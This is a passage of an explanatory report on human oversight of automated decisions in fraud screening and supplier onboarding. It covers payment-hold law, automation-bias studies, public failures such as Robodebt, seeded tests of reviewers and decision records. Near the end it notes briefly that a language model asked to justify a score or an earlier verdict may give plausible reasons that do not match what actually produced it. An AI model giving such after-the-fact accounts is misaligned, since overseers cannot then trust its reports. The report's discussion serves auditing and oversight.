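Default decisions can also break the law. If software refuses an individual's application because it expired before anyone examined it, the refusal is a solely automated decision, regardless of its label in the escalation rule. From July 2027, an EU bank that accepts a customer by default will have a similar problem, because acceptance will also require meaningful human intervention.

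Alternatively, the case can be escalated a second time, to a manager or another team. This helps if the second person has time set aside; otherwise the case only moves to a different queue. A manager who could take ten cases a day would raise the team's capacity from 66 to 76, and at 65 arrivals a day the average time would fall from a day to about 45 minutes.

The other option is to extend the hold but narrow it. The seller could resume trading while the platform holds the proceeds of the suspicious sales, and the new supplier could accept a small order that the buyer pays for after delivery. This reduces the harm from waiting, but nobody has to decide the case, so an organisation could keep extending the hold for months.

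A sensible rule sets two deadlines for a waiting case. At the first, the organisation passes the case to a named senior person, limits the hold to the action it could not undo, and gives the affected person a new date. At the second, the senior person must decide on the available evidence and give reasons. If the narrower hold would still stop someone's income, the first deadline should be short enough for the senior person to decide the same day.

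Silent approval is acceptable for small, reversible cases, such as a €50 invoice to be paid into an account the buyer has used for years. The organisation should choose those cases in advance and include them in its diagnostic audits.

### How long the law lets a payment wait

The law sometimes sets the deadline for a decision. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the payee's account within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation by then, it must immediately restore the payer's account. No person can review a payment in that time, so the software has to send it or reject it.

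According to the regulation's recitals, banks that screened every instant transfer for sanctions flagged a very high number, most of which involved nobody on a list. Because nobody could check the flagged transfers in time, the banks rejected them. The regulation now requires banks to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and to stop screening each instant transfer for that purpose. A buyer can likewise verify a supplier's account when the supplier provides it, well before any invoice is due.

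The 10-second limit for instant transfers starts when the bank receives the order, so it doesn't restrict the buyer's own review before that. The buyer can ask its bank to set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment. The bank must then refuse any instant transfer above that amount, and the buyer can send the money by ordinary transfer after a check. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant transfers since 9 October 2025, and banks elsewhere in the EU must do so by 9 July 2027.

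In the UK, money from an ordinary payment must normally reach the payee by the end of the next business day, according to the RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay a payment for longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. That person may be the payee, according to the UK government's *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024*.

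The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), sets out the deadlines. For an order that the bank receives on a Tuesday, in a week without public holidays, they are:

| What the bank must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Establish reasonable grounds for suspicion | End of Wednesday |
| Tell the payer about the delay, the reason and what the bank needs, unless this would be unlawful | As soon as possible, and by the end of Wednesday |
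| Carry out or refuse the payment | End of the following Monday |

If the bank has no reasonable grounds by Wednesday evening, it loses the power to delay the payment. Time an alert spends unread counts against the time the law allows for an investigation. In the queue model, a team that receives 65 cases a day would leave 37% of them open after one working day and 14% after two, so many alerts could miss this deadline.

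Reasonable grounds must have an objective factual basis. The FCA says an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the payee's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it has cleared it, and may not wait until the fourth day as a matter of policy.

The bank must also cover interest and charges that the delay causes, including a third party's late-payment fee, even if it eventually refuses the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. The FCA expects banks to record how long each delay lasted and whether they completed the payment. A bank needs those records to show that its holds are usually brief.

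The power covers only sterling payments made wholly within the UK, and it excludes payments that the payee initiates, such as card payments. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the power won't apply to them, so a finance team should check its contract before relying on the bank to delay a suspicious payment.

The EU is also changing its rules on ordinary payments. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes rules that require the payee's bank to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, and the payer's bank to refuse a payment if the payee's name and account identifier don't match. A parliamentary committee approved the package on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026).

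### When the organisation may not explain the hold

Notifying a customer is hardest when a bank suspects them of money laundering. Article 73 of the EU's Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, forbids banks and other regulated firms from telling a customer that they have reported a suspicion or are assessing one. National laws already contain similar bans on what lawyers call tipping off. In the UK, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for someone in a regulated firm to reveal such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation.

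The FCA explains that a UK bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against money-laundering charges. Under the 2002 Act, the agency has seven working days to refuse. If it doesn't reply, the bank may proceed, so the law itself uses silent approval here. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. An innocent customer could go without the money for more than a month and never learn why.

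The ban protects the report and the investigation, so the bank can usually confirm that a payment is late, which the customer can see anyway, and request ordinary documents. Staff should check the wording with whoever handles the reports. They should not invent a technical fault, because the customer may make plans based on the false explanation.

If a bank gives detailed reasons for every hold except those it has reported, customers can learn that a missing reason means a report. It is safer to send the same short first message for every hold and add details later where the law allows. Most manufacturers and other ordinary buyers don't file such reports, so they can seldom cite the ban on disclosing them as a reason not to inform a supplier.

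## How the reviewer should examine a case

The review screen often shows the system's score or recommendation above the evidence. This layout saves time, but it encourages the reviewer to look for reasons to agree. It is safer to show the evidence first and the system's output later.

| Step | Error it should prevent | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the source evidence | Missing a fact that a summary left out | Studies of summaries, mostly in medicine |
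| 2. Write down a provisional view | Adopting the system's answer without noticing | Experiments outside fraud |
| 3. Open the score and any objections | Overlooking something that the system or a colleague found | Mixed results with fraud analysts |
| 4. Seek missing evidence | Guessing from an incomplete file | Court cases and public inquiries |
| 5. Decide | Letting a default or a deadline decide | Public inquiries |
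| 6. Give reasons | Approving a case that nobody examined | Mostly indirect |

For example, a company receives an emailed request to pay Tarn Pumps's €180,000 invoice into a new bank account. The reviewer reads the email, the contract, the supplier record and the result of the payee check, then writes, "Do not pay yet. Nothing except the email shows that the supplier asked for this." The software then reveals the fraud score and any objections. The reviewer calls the number in the contract, decides, and records which facts were decisive.

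The provisional view can also be used later to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes doing this by counting the cases in which a person abandoned a correct first judgment for a wrong output from the system. The organisation must have stored the first judgment to make this count.

### How often people accept a wrong recommendation

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who rely too heavily on a system may follow its bad advice or miss problems it did not flag. In fraud screening, a missed problem can be especially harmful, because nobody has a reason to recheck a case with a low-risk score.

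A study of 27 radiologists suggests how large the effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had them rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures show that experience gives only partial protection, but they don't predict what happens in a clinic, where a real product should make fewer mistakes than this simulated one.

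Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

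A warning about the particular case may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, in which three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. Three other language models produced the ratings, and a reviewer might come to rely too heavily on the ratings instead.

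In fraud screening, the reviewer could see a simpler warning that the model was trained on few companies of this legal form, or that an essential check did not run.

### Whether to show the score first or last

The main argument for showing the score last is that a reviewer can't form an independent view after seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance.

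People who answer first can still benefit from seeing the system's opinion afterwards. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), 162 participants answered questions, read a language model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Because everyone answered first, the experiment doesn't show whether this order is better than reading the analysis first.

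Showing the score first saves time, which is sometimes the priority. If someone may be emptying a customer's account, an analyst should see the alert immediately and place a short hold, then examine the evidence before deciding on any longer-lasting action. The system can also use the score to choose which case a reviewer opens next without displaying it.

Even when the score is hidden, a reviewer knows that the system escalated the case for some reason. Mixing diagnostic audits into the same queue weakens this clue. If a third of the cases are random checks on automatic approvals, the reviewer has less reason to suspect a case just because it is in the queue.

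The reviewer shouldn't ignore the score after seeing it. A well-calibrated model may be more accurate than the reviewer on ordinary cases, and a disagreement between them is a good reason to look for more evidence. But a reviewer who changes a provisional view should name the fact that changed it, because citing a high score doesn't explain what the reviewer had missed.

### What fraud analysts did with scores and explanations

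Two earlier experiments tested the same three professional fraud analysts on real card payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had scored all of these payments in the review band. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data with the score and an explanation. The explanations listed the six factors that had most affected the score, as calculated by three standard methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

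*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) used 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa et al., 2022) used 500 payments for each condition, kept the real fraud rate of 15%, and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague.

| Study and information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Seconds per payment |
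|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and explanation | 300 per method | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data only | 500 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 500 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and explanation | 500 per method | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 |

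The score made the analysts faster in both studies. It made them less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second, and both differences were statistically significant. The second study is closer to ordinary work. Half the payments in the first were fraudulent, and analysts who expect fraud to be uncommon may judge badly in that situation.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is uncommon, however. Approving every payment in the second study would have been 85% accurate, better than any result in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud as three times the payment's value and a wrongful refusal as 0.8 times. By this measure, the analysts lost 9.5% with the data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If fraudulent payments were of average size, approving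 everything would have lost about 13%, so the analysts reduced losses in both cases.

The explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone in either study, and in the second they slowed the analysts down. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried irrelevant explanations, which cited details such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address, and the analysts lost about as much revenue with these as with the real ones. Yet the analysts felt better informed by the real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation.

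*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make the system's output easy to verify. For example, a reviewer can check a statement that the account holder's name differs from the supplier's, but can't do much with a statement that account age added 0.13 to the score.

The analysts missed at least half the frauds under every condition. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers catch 85% or 55%. If a reviewer catches 49% and wrongly refuses 12%, and each kind of mistake costs the same as in those calculations, a €40 review is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is between about 3% and 14%. These payments were difficult for the model to classify, and three analysts at one retailer can't represent the profession. But an organisation that has never measured how many frauds its reviewers catch shouldn't assume that they catch most of them.

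### When a language model writes the summary

A summary can mislead a reviewer by omitting something, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot see the omission. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a program to find omissions in language models' summaries of hospital records. They trained it on summaries that clinicians had written before such models came into wide use, and used it to find important sentences in the record that the model's summary did not cover. Two doctors examined its findings for 25 admissions. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one doctor accepted.

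A similar tool could help fraud reviewers. Summaries in this test cost $0.03 to $0.13 each. But the tool learns which facts people usually include, so it may omit one they usually leave out, such as the country of the supplier's bank, even when that fact would expose a fraud.

Summaries can also alter evidence. For example, *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) notes that a language model's safeguards might remove a witness's swearing from a transcript or summary. The paper warns that omissions and additions could make a police case look stronger or weaker than it is. In a supplier review, the exact wording of a suspicious email may matter more than its general meaning.

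The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Caseworkers with access to the summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts. A check of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the tool.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Technical specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial can't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the bad ones. The caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people affected by automation bias often don't realise it. In the survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount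 of information. Some complained that it did not show where in the transcript each statement came from.

In April 2026, a member of parliament asked how the Home Office would stop faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), stressed that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. A person is therefore responsible for the decision, but may still base it on an incomplete summary.

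A buyer that uses summaries should link each statement in them to its source and have the reviewer open the documents that could change the outcome. For a supplier with a 200-page file, this might mean reading in full the bank letter, the register entry and the emails about payment, and using the summary for the rest. A person should regularly compare a random sample of summaries with the complete files. If 9% of a buyer's summaries were faulty, a sample of 50 would have a 99% chance of containing at least one.

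### Looking for what the file lacks

A score can make reviewers less likely to seek more evidence. In the second fraud experiment, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments when they saw only the data and 2.2% when they also saw the score. With the score, they were sure of their decisions twice as often but caught almost the same share of frauds. Escalation normally leads to further research or a call to the customer, which Amarasinghe and colleagues describe as slower but much more likely to produce the right decision.

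The reviewer should therefore ask what evidence would change the provisional view, and try to get it if the case is serious enough. Getting new evidence is also how a person can most improve on the software. An analyst who studies the same data as the model may only repeat its work, whereas calling the supplier provides information that was not available to the model.

The affected person is often the best source of information. Contacting them also provides evidence that a real review took place, as an interview did in the Uber case. Asking a question such as "Why does your bank account have a different name?" usually takes a few minutes, and a good answer can end the review.

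### Second reviewers and speed targets

A second reviewer is useful only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 15% of frauds and the payment goes ahead only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 2.25% of frauds. If the second reviewer sees the first decision and copies it in half the cases, both miss 8.6%.

For Tarn Pumps's €180,000 invoice, with a 1.1% chance of fraud, an independent second review would prevent an expected loss of about €250. A second reviewer who often follows the first reviewer's decision would prevent about €125, which is still more than the review's €40 cost. For an ordinary application with a 1% chance of fraud and €20,000 at risk, even an independent second review would prevent only about €25, so the organisation should reserve second reviews for its most serious cases.

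Two reviewers also refuse more honest people if either can refuse alone. If each wrongly refuses 3% of honest people, the combined rate would rise to almost 6%. It is better to let either reviewer pause the case and have a senior person settle the disagreement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has a checklist on human intervention that similarly suggests review by two people, escalation to senior management and a tie-breaker for high-stakes decisions.

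Speed targets can discourage careful review. If a reviewer has 20 minutes per case and reaching a supplier takes 35, the easiest way to meet the target is not to call. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting evidence on whether time pressure itself increases automation bias, and the effect may depend on the task. There is better evidence that people agree with a system when disagreeing takes more work.

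In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who favoured it.

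Many organisations use review software that lets a reviewer agree with an automated decision in one click but requires a written justification and a manager's approval to disagree. They can fix this by requiring the same amount of explanation for both, including at least one fact from the file. They can also stop counting the time a reviewer spends waiting for evidence, and judge reviewers on accuracy as well as speed.

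### Three public failures

Three government programmes treated a computer match or a risk score as proof, and all three failed. They failed for different reasons, and more careful reviewers would not have prevented every failure.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, which could create a difference where none existed. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days, the system could record a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the sum in dispute. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used.

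The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when a person took part, but human involvement may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received those with clearer evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean very little, so the lower rate doesn't show what a careful review would have achieved. Even so, a process in which 44% of fraud findings are wrong is unacceptable.

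Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, relied on an unlawful calculation. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, although she earned nothing in those months. The law required the calculation to use her actual income for each fortnight.

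Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, according to the royal commission's July 2023 report on the scheme. The commission also found that recipients now had to disprove the debt, whereas officials had previously made enquiries with employers. The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A reviewer who checked only the calculation would have found it correct and approved an unlawful debt.

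In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials had demanded the whole year's benefit back for small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' contribution. Courts had accepted this reading of the law for years, until the highest administrative court reversed its position in October 2019 and held that the administration could reduce the demand.

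The administration also used a model to choose applications for closer checks. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model unlawfully used nationality as a factor. Staff examined the applications the model selected, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff received no information about why an application had a high score.

| Case | Model or calculation | Legal rule | Review |
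|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Treated differences between records as signs of fraud | Fraud requires intent, which an unanswered questionnaire does not prove | None for most findings, and weak for the rest |
| Robodebt | Spread annual income evenly | The law required actual fortnightly income | Officials no longer made the enquiries that could have exposed the error |
| Dutch benefits | Used nationality to select applications | Officials and courts believed that small mistakes required full repayment | Staff did not know why the model had selected a case |

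Competent reviewers would have helped most in Michigan, where asking the claimant could often have settled the matter. In Australia and the Netherlands, reviewers also needed someone with the power to change the rule. A reviewer who sees the same injustice in 50 files should be able to stop the process and get a legal opinion, instead of correcting each file separately.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

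In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan compares what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people behave. London police officers, for example, judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but usually to detain people whom the scores would have released.

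Green also argues that if officials believe a reviewer will catch mistakes, they may adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. When it fails, they can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose the system.

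He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The score would serve a purpose only if it changed the sentence, and in that case the safeguard would have failed.

The most important reply to Green for fraud screening and supplier onboarding is that much of Green's evidence concerns people who second-guess a prediction using roughly the same information as the model. A reviewer who calls a supplier or interviews a driver has new information. Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one is weaker when a phone call can show that the prediction was wrong.

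Defenders of oversight can also point to Michigan, where findings were wrong less often when staff were involved. Green could answer that 44% of those findings were still wrong, which supports his view, since a manager who knew only that staff had taken part might have assumed that the findings were sound.

Green proposes an alternative to relying on human review as a safeguard, and it doesn't leave the software to decide alone. A public body would first have to justify using the system at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that justification before the body may use the system. A private buyer is unlikely to seek public approval, but it can apply the first part by not counting human review as a safeguard until it has tested the reviewers.

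His strongest point holds even if reviewers are excellent. A reviewer who applied the Robodebt formula perfectly would have made an unlawful scheme look more respectable. Someone other than the person who reviews individual cases has to decide whether the organisation should use the rule or model at all.

### Signs that a review is nominal

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. These answers don't show whether the checks find anything. An organisation's own records are more informative, although each warning sign in them can have an innocent explanation.

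| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never reverse the system | The system is accurate | Test cases in which its recommendation is wrong |
| Decisions take seconds | The case needs only one quick comparison | Compare the time with how long it takes to open and read the necessary documents |
| Many cases have identical reasons | The cases are alike | Look for a fact that belongs to the individual case |
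| Reviewers need approval to overrule the system | Every decision needs a second signature | Check whether agreeing needs one too |

Several signs together are more worrying than one. If reviewers decide 400 cases in a row in under ten seconds each, never open the attached documents and give "consistent with risk indicators" as the reason every time, the software is probably making the decisions.

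A reviewer who has a button to overrule the system may still lack the authority in practice, because they know that a manager questions everyone who uses it. An organisation can check for this by asking reviewers privately when they last overruled the system and what happened next.

### Why a low reversal rate proves nothing

Suppose two organisations each review 10,000 recommendations, and reviewers reverse 100 of them, or 1%.

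| | Accurate system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse | 90 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers reverse | 10 | 20 |
| Total reversals | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 940 |

The two organisations have the same reversal rate, but the second makes 47 times as many wrong decisions. A higher rate is not necessarily better, because reviewers can reverse correct recommendations, as the American judges often did. A target such as "reverse at least 5%" would encourage reviewers to overrule the system at random.

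The rate combines three quantities. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of those that reviewers reverse, and e the share of correct recommendations that they reverse by mistake:

reversal rate = w × s + (1 − w) × e

One equation isn't enough to find three unknowns. The organisation can measure s and e by slipping seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers, into the ordinary queue. Airports test their screening staff in the same way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

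Suppose each organisation seeds 50 cases in which the system's recommendation is wrong. The attentive reviewers would catch about 45 and the inattentive ones about 4, a difference that chance could hardly explain. The organisation can then estimate how often its system is wrong:

w = (reversal rate − e) / (s − e)

This gives 1% for the accurate system and 10% for the poor one. The estimate becomes unreliable if s is close to e, because the reviewers' reversals then provide almost no information about the system. Measuring a small e precisely would also take hundreds of correct recommendations. The organisation should therefore compare the result with a sample of real cases that other people have re-examined from the beginning.

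### How to run seeded tests

Good test cases are old files with known outcomes, given new names and dates. Some should contain a fraud that the system labels as safe, and others an honest supplier that it labels as fraudulent. The organisation should also include cases where the recommendation is right, since otherwise a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that tests exist but not which cases they are, and the software must prevent a test from triggering a real payment or letter.

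The more closely the tests resemble real work, the better they measure how well reviewers do it. If every test contains an obvious forgery, reviewers will do well on the tests and still miss subtle frauds. Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert than usual, which inflates their scores but may improve their real reviews.

A small number of tests can reveal a serious problem but can't rank reviewers. If a reviewer misses all 20 wrong recommendations in a test, the organisation can be 95% confident that this person catches fewer than 14% of wrong recommendations in general. If one reviewer catches 16 of the 20 and another catches 13, the difference may be due to chance.

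Giving similar test cases to reviewers both with and without the system's recommendation helps to explain the misses:

| Frauds caught without a recommendation | Frauds caught when the system says "safe" | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | No sign of automation bias |
| 85% | 40% | Reviewers defer to the system |
| 40% | 38% | Reviewers lack the skill, time or information to recognise the fraud |

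Showing the score later could help reviewers who defer to it. It would not help reviewers who catch 40% either way, because they need better evidence, more time or more training before their approval means much.

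## How to write the rules and record each decision

An instruction such as "escalate suspicious suppliers" leaves whoever is on duty to decide what counts as suspicious. One employee might escalate Tarn Pumps because it failed the bank-account check, while another approves it because it passed the other four checks, and both could claim to have followed the instruction. The instruction also doesn't specify who should receive the case, how soon they must decide, or whether the supplier may make deliveries in the meantime.

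### The parts of an escalation rule

A better rule settles these questions before a case arises. The rule below covers a new supplier whose bank account seems to belong to someone else. Its sums and deadlines are only examples.

| Part | What it must settle | Completed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which cases the rule covers | Every new supplier, including sole traders, before the first approval. A separate rule covers changes to an existing supplier's account |
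| Trigger | The fact that starts an escalation | The account check returns a close match or no match for the registered name, or two attempts a day apart return no result. Software may clear differences on a fixed list, such as "Ltd" for "Limited". The fraud score and the other checks make no difference |
| Required evidence | What the reviewer needs before approving | The original result, a register entry that the buyer obtained itself, and confirmation of the account from someone reached through contact details that the applicant did not supply |
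| Reviewer and authority | Who decides, and what they may do | A trained finance employee who has not worked on the application and may approve, refuse or ask for more evidence without a manager's consent |
| Deadline | When a decision is due, and what happens if nobody makes it | Five working days. The case then goes to the head of accounts payable, who has five more |
| Interim treatment | What the supplier may do while it waits | Orders may go ahead once the supplier knows that payment must wait. The buyer pays nothing into the account |
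| Closure standard | What counts as an answer to the objection | Evidence of whether the account holder may collect the supplier's payments. A pass on another check does not count, and neither does "reviewed, OK" |
| Exceptions | Who may depart from the rule, and how far | The finance director, in writing, for one order of up to €10,000. Nobody may make an exception if the real company denies applying |
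| Owner | Who answers for the rule's results | The financial controller |
| Version | Which text applied to a case | Version 3, in force from 1 January 2026 |
| Review date | When the owner must reconsider the rule | 1 July 2026, or sooner if the results pass a set limit |

The owner can test whether two people would apply the rule the same way by giving them the same 50 old files and comparing their answers. Overall agreement is misleading because most files are easy. Suppose each person escalates five files and they agree on 46 of the 50, or 92%. Two people who each picked five files at random would agree on about 82%. The two reviewers agree on only three of the seven files that at least one of them escalates. The owner should ask them about the other four, since each disagreement may come from an undefined word.

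A new type of fraud may not match any exactly worded trigger, so the organisation can let any employee escalate any case, as long as they write down the fact that worries them. The reviewer needs something to check, such as "the phone number belongs to a different company", rather than "something feels wrong". Suppliers should be able to read the general procedure, but the buyer should keep the amounts private, because a fraudster who knows that exceptions stop at €10,000 could ask for €9,900.

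### A completed record for Tarn Pumps

A decision record should let someone new to the case understand how it was decided. This example applies the rule to Tarn Pumps's original application. The names, dates and events are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and rule | Tarn Pumps Ltd, new supplier. Bank-account rule, version 3 |
| First findings | 2 March 2026, 09:12. Registration, tax number, ownership and sanctions: pass. All four used the same vendor's copy of the register entry. Bank account: fail |
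| Objection as first made | "The holder of this account is not Tarn Pumps Ltd." The bank did not give the holder's name |
| Question to settle | May the account holder collect Tarn Pumps's payments? |
| Provisional view | 2 March, 14:05, before the reviewer saw the score: "Do not approve yet. The four passes tell us nothing about the account" |
| Estimate shown afterwards | 22% chance of fraud, counting the four passes as one source |
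| Interim treatment | Orders allowed, payments blocked. The buyer told the supplier on 2 March |
| Steps taken | 3 March: the supplier said that its parent, Tarn Group Ltd, collects its payments. 4 March: the reviewer obtained the register entry, which names Tarn Group as the owner. Two calls to Tarn Group went unanswered. 5 March: its finance manager, reached on a number from the register, read out the same account number and confirmed the arrangement |
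| What remains unknown | The buyer has no bank document that names the account holder. Only one person at Tarn Group has confirmed the account |
| Decision | Approve. A second person at Tarn Group must confirm the account before the first payment |
| Who decided | Miriam Okafor, finance, 6 March, 11:20. She had not worked on the application |
| Reasons | "The parent confirmed the account through a contact that the applicant did not give us. This answers the objection. I gave the other four passes no weight on this question" |
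| Remaining disagreement | None. The purchasing manager asked on 3 March for a faster approval. This did not affect the decision |
| Later outcome | To complete on 7 September: any fraud, complaint or correction |
| Deletion | Copies of identity documents on 6 April. The rest when the time limit for contract claims has passed |

If staff had replaced the first finding with a pass, the file would show five passes and no explanation for four days of work. If the account later proves fraudulent, the entry on what remains unknown lets an investigator see at once how much the approval depended on one phone call.

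Most cases need a much shorter record. For an automatic approval, the software can store the check results, score, cut-offs and version numbers without anyone typing, much as in Deng's example. It can also fill in about half of the table above, but the reviewer has to supply the provisional view, the steps taken, the remaining doubts and the reasons.

Agents built on language models need further log entries. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on how organisations manage them. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator wants organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly. It suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. For a supplier check, the log should therefore include the documents the agent opened, the results its tools returned and the version of the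 policy it consulted. Every entry also needs the case number, to avoid the untraceable logs that Guda and colleagues described.

### Why reasons written afterwards are not evidence

Suppose a reviewer clicks "refuse" and a language model then writes the reasons from the file and the outcome. The model has no information about which documents the reviewer opened or what persuaded them, and it could have written an equally fluent case for approval from the same file. A manager can test this by asking the model to justify both outcomes. The written reasons therefore can't show whether the reviewer spent half an hour on the case or four seconds.

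The same problem arises when software made the decision. A model asked to explain a high fraud score may mention the mismatched bank account because a reader would expect that reason, even though the score rose because the company was new. Asking an agent to explain its earlier verdict doesn't solve the problem, because it generates a new answer from whatever text it receives, and nothing ensures that the answer matches the computation behind the verdict. Reasons that the agent wrote before its verdict are better evidence because they existed at the time, but they may still omit what mattered. The log of documents and tool results is a more reliable record of what information the agent had.

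People also invent reasons after the event, so the record stores the reviewer's provisional view with a timestamp. A language model can still turn the finished record into a plain letter. The reviewer should check that every reason in the letter appears in the record, and the organisation should store the letter as a later document with its own date.

### What an applicant can ask to know

The GDPR gives individuals a right to a copy of their personal data, which normally includes what a reviewer wrote about them. Staff should therefore write notes they would be willing to let the applicant read. Tarn Pumps Ltd doesn't have this right because it is a company, but its directors have it for data about themselves.

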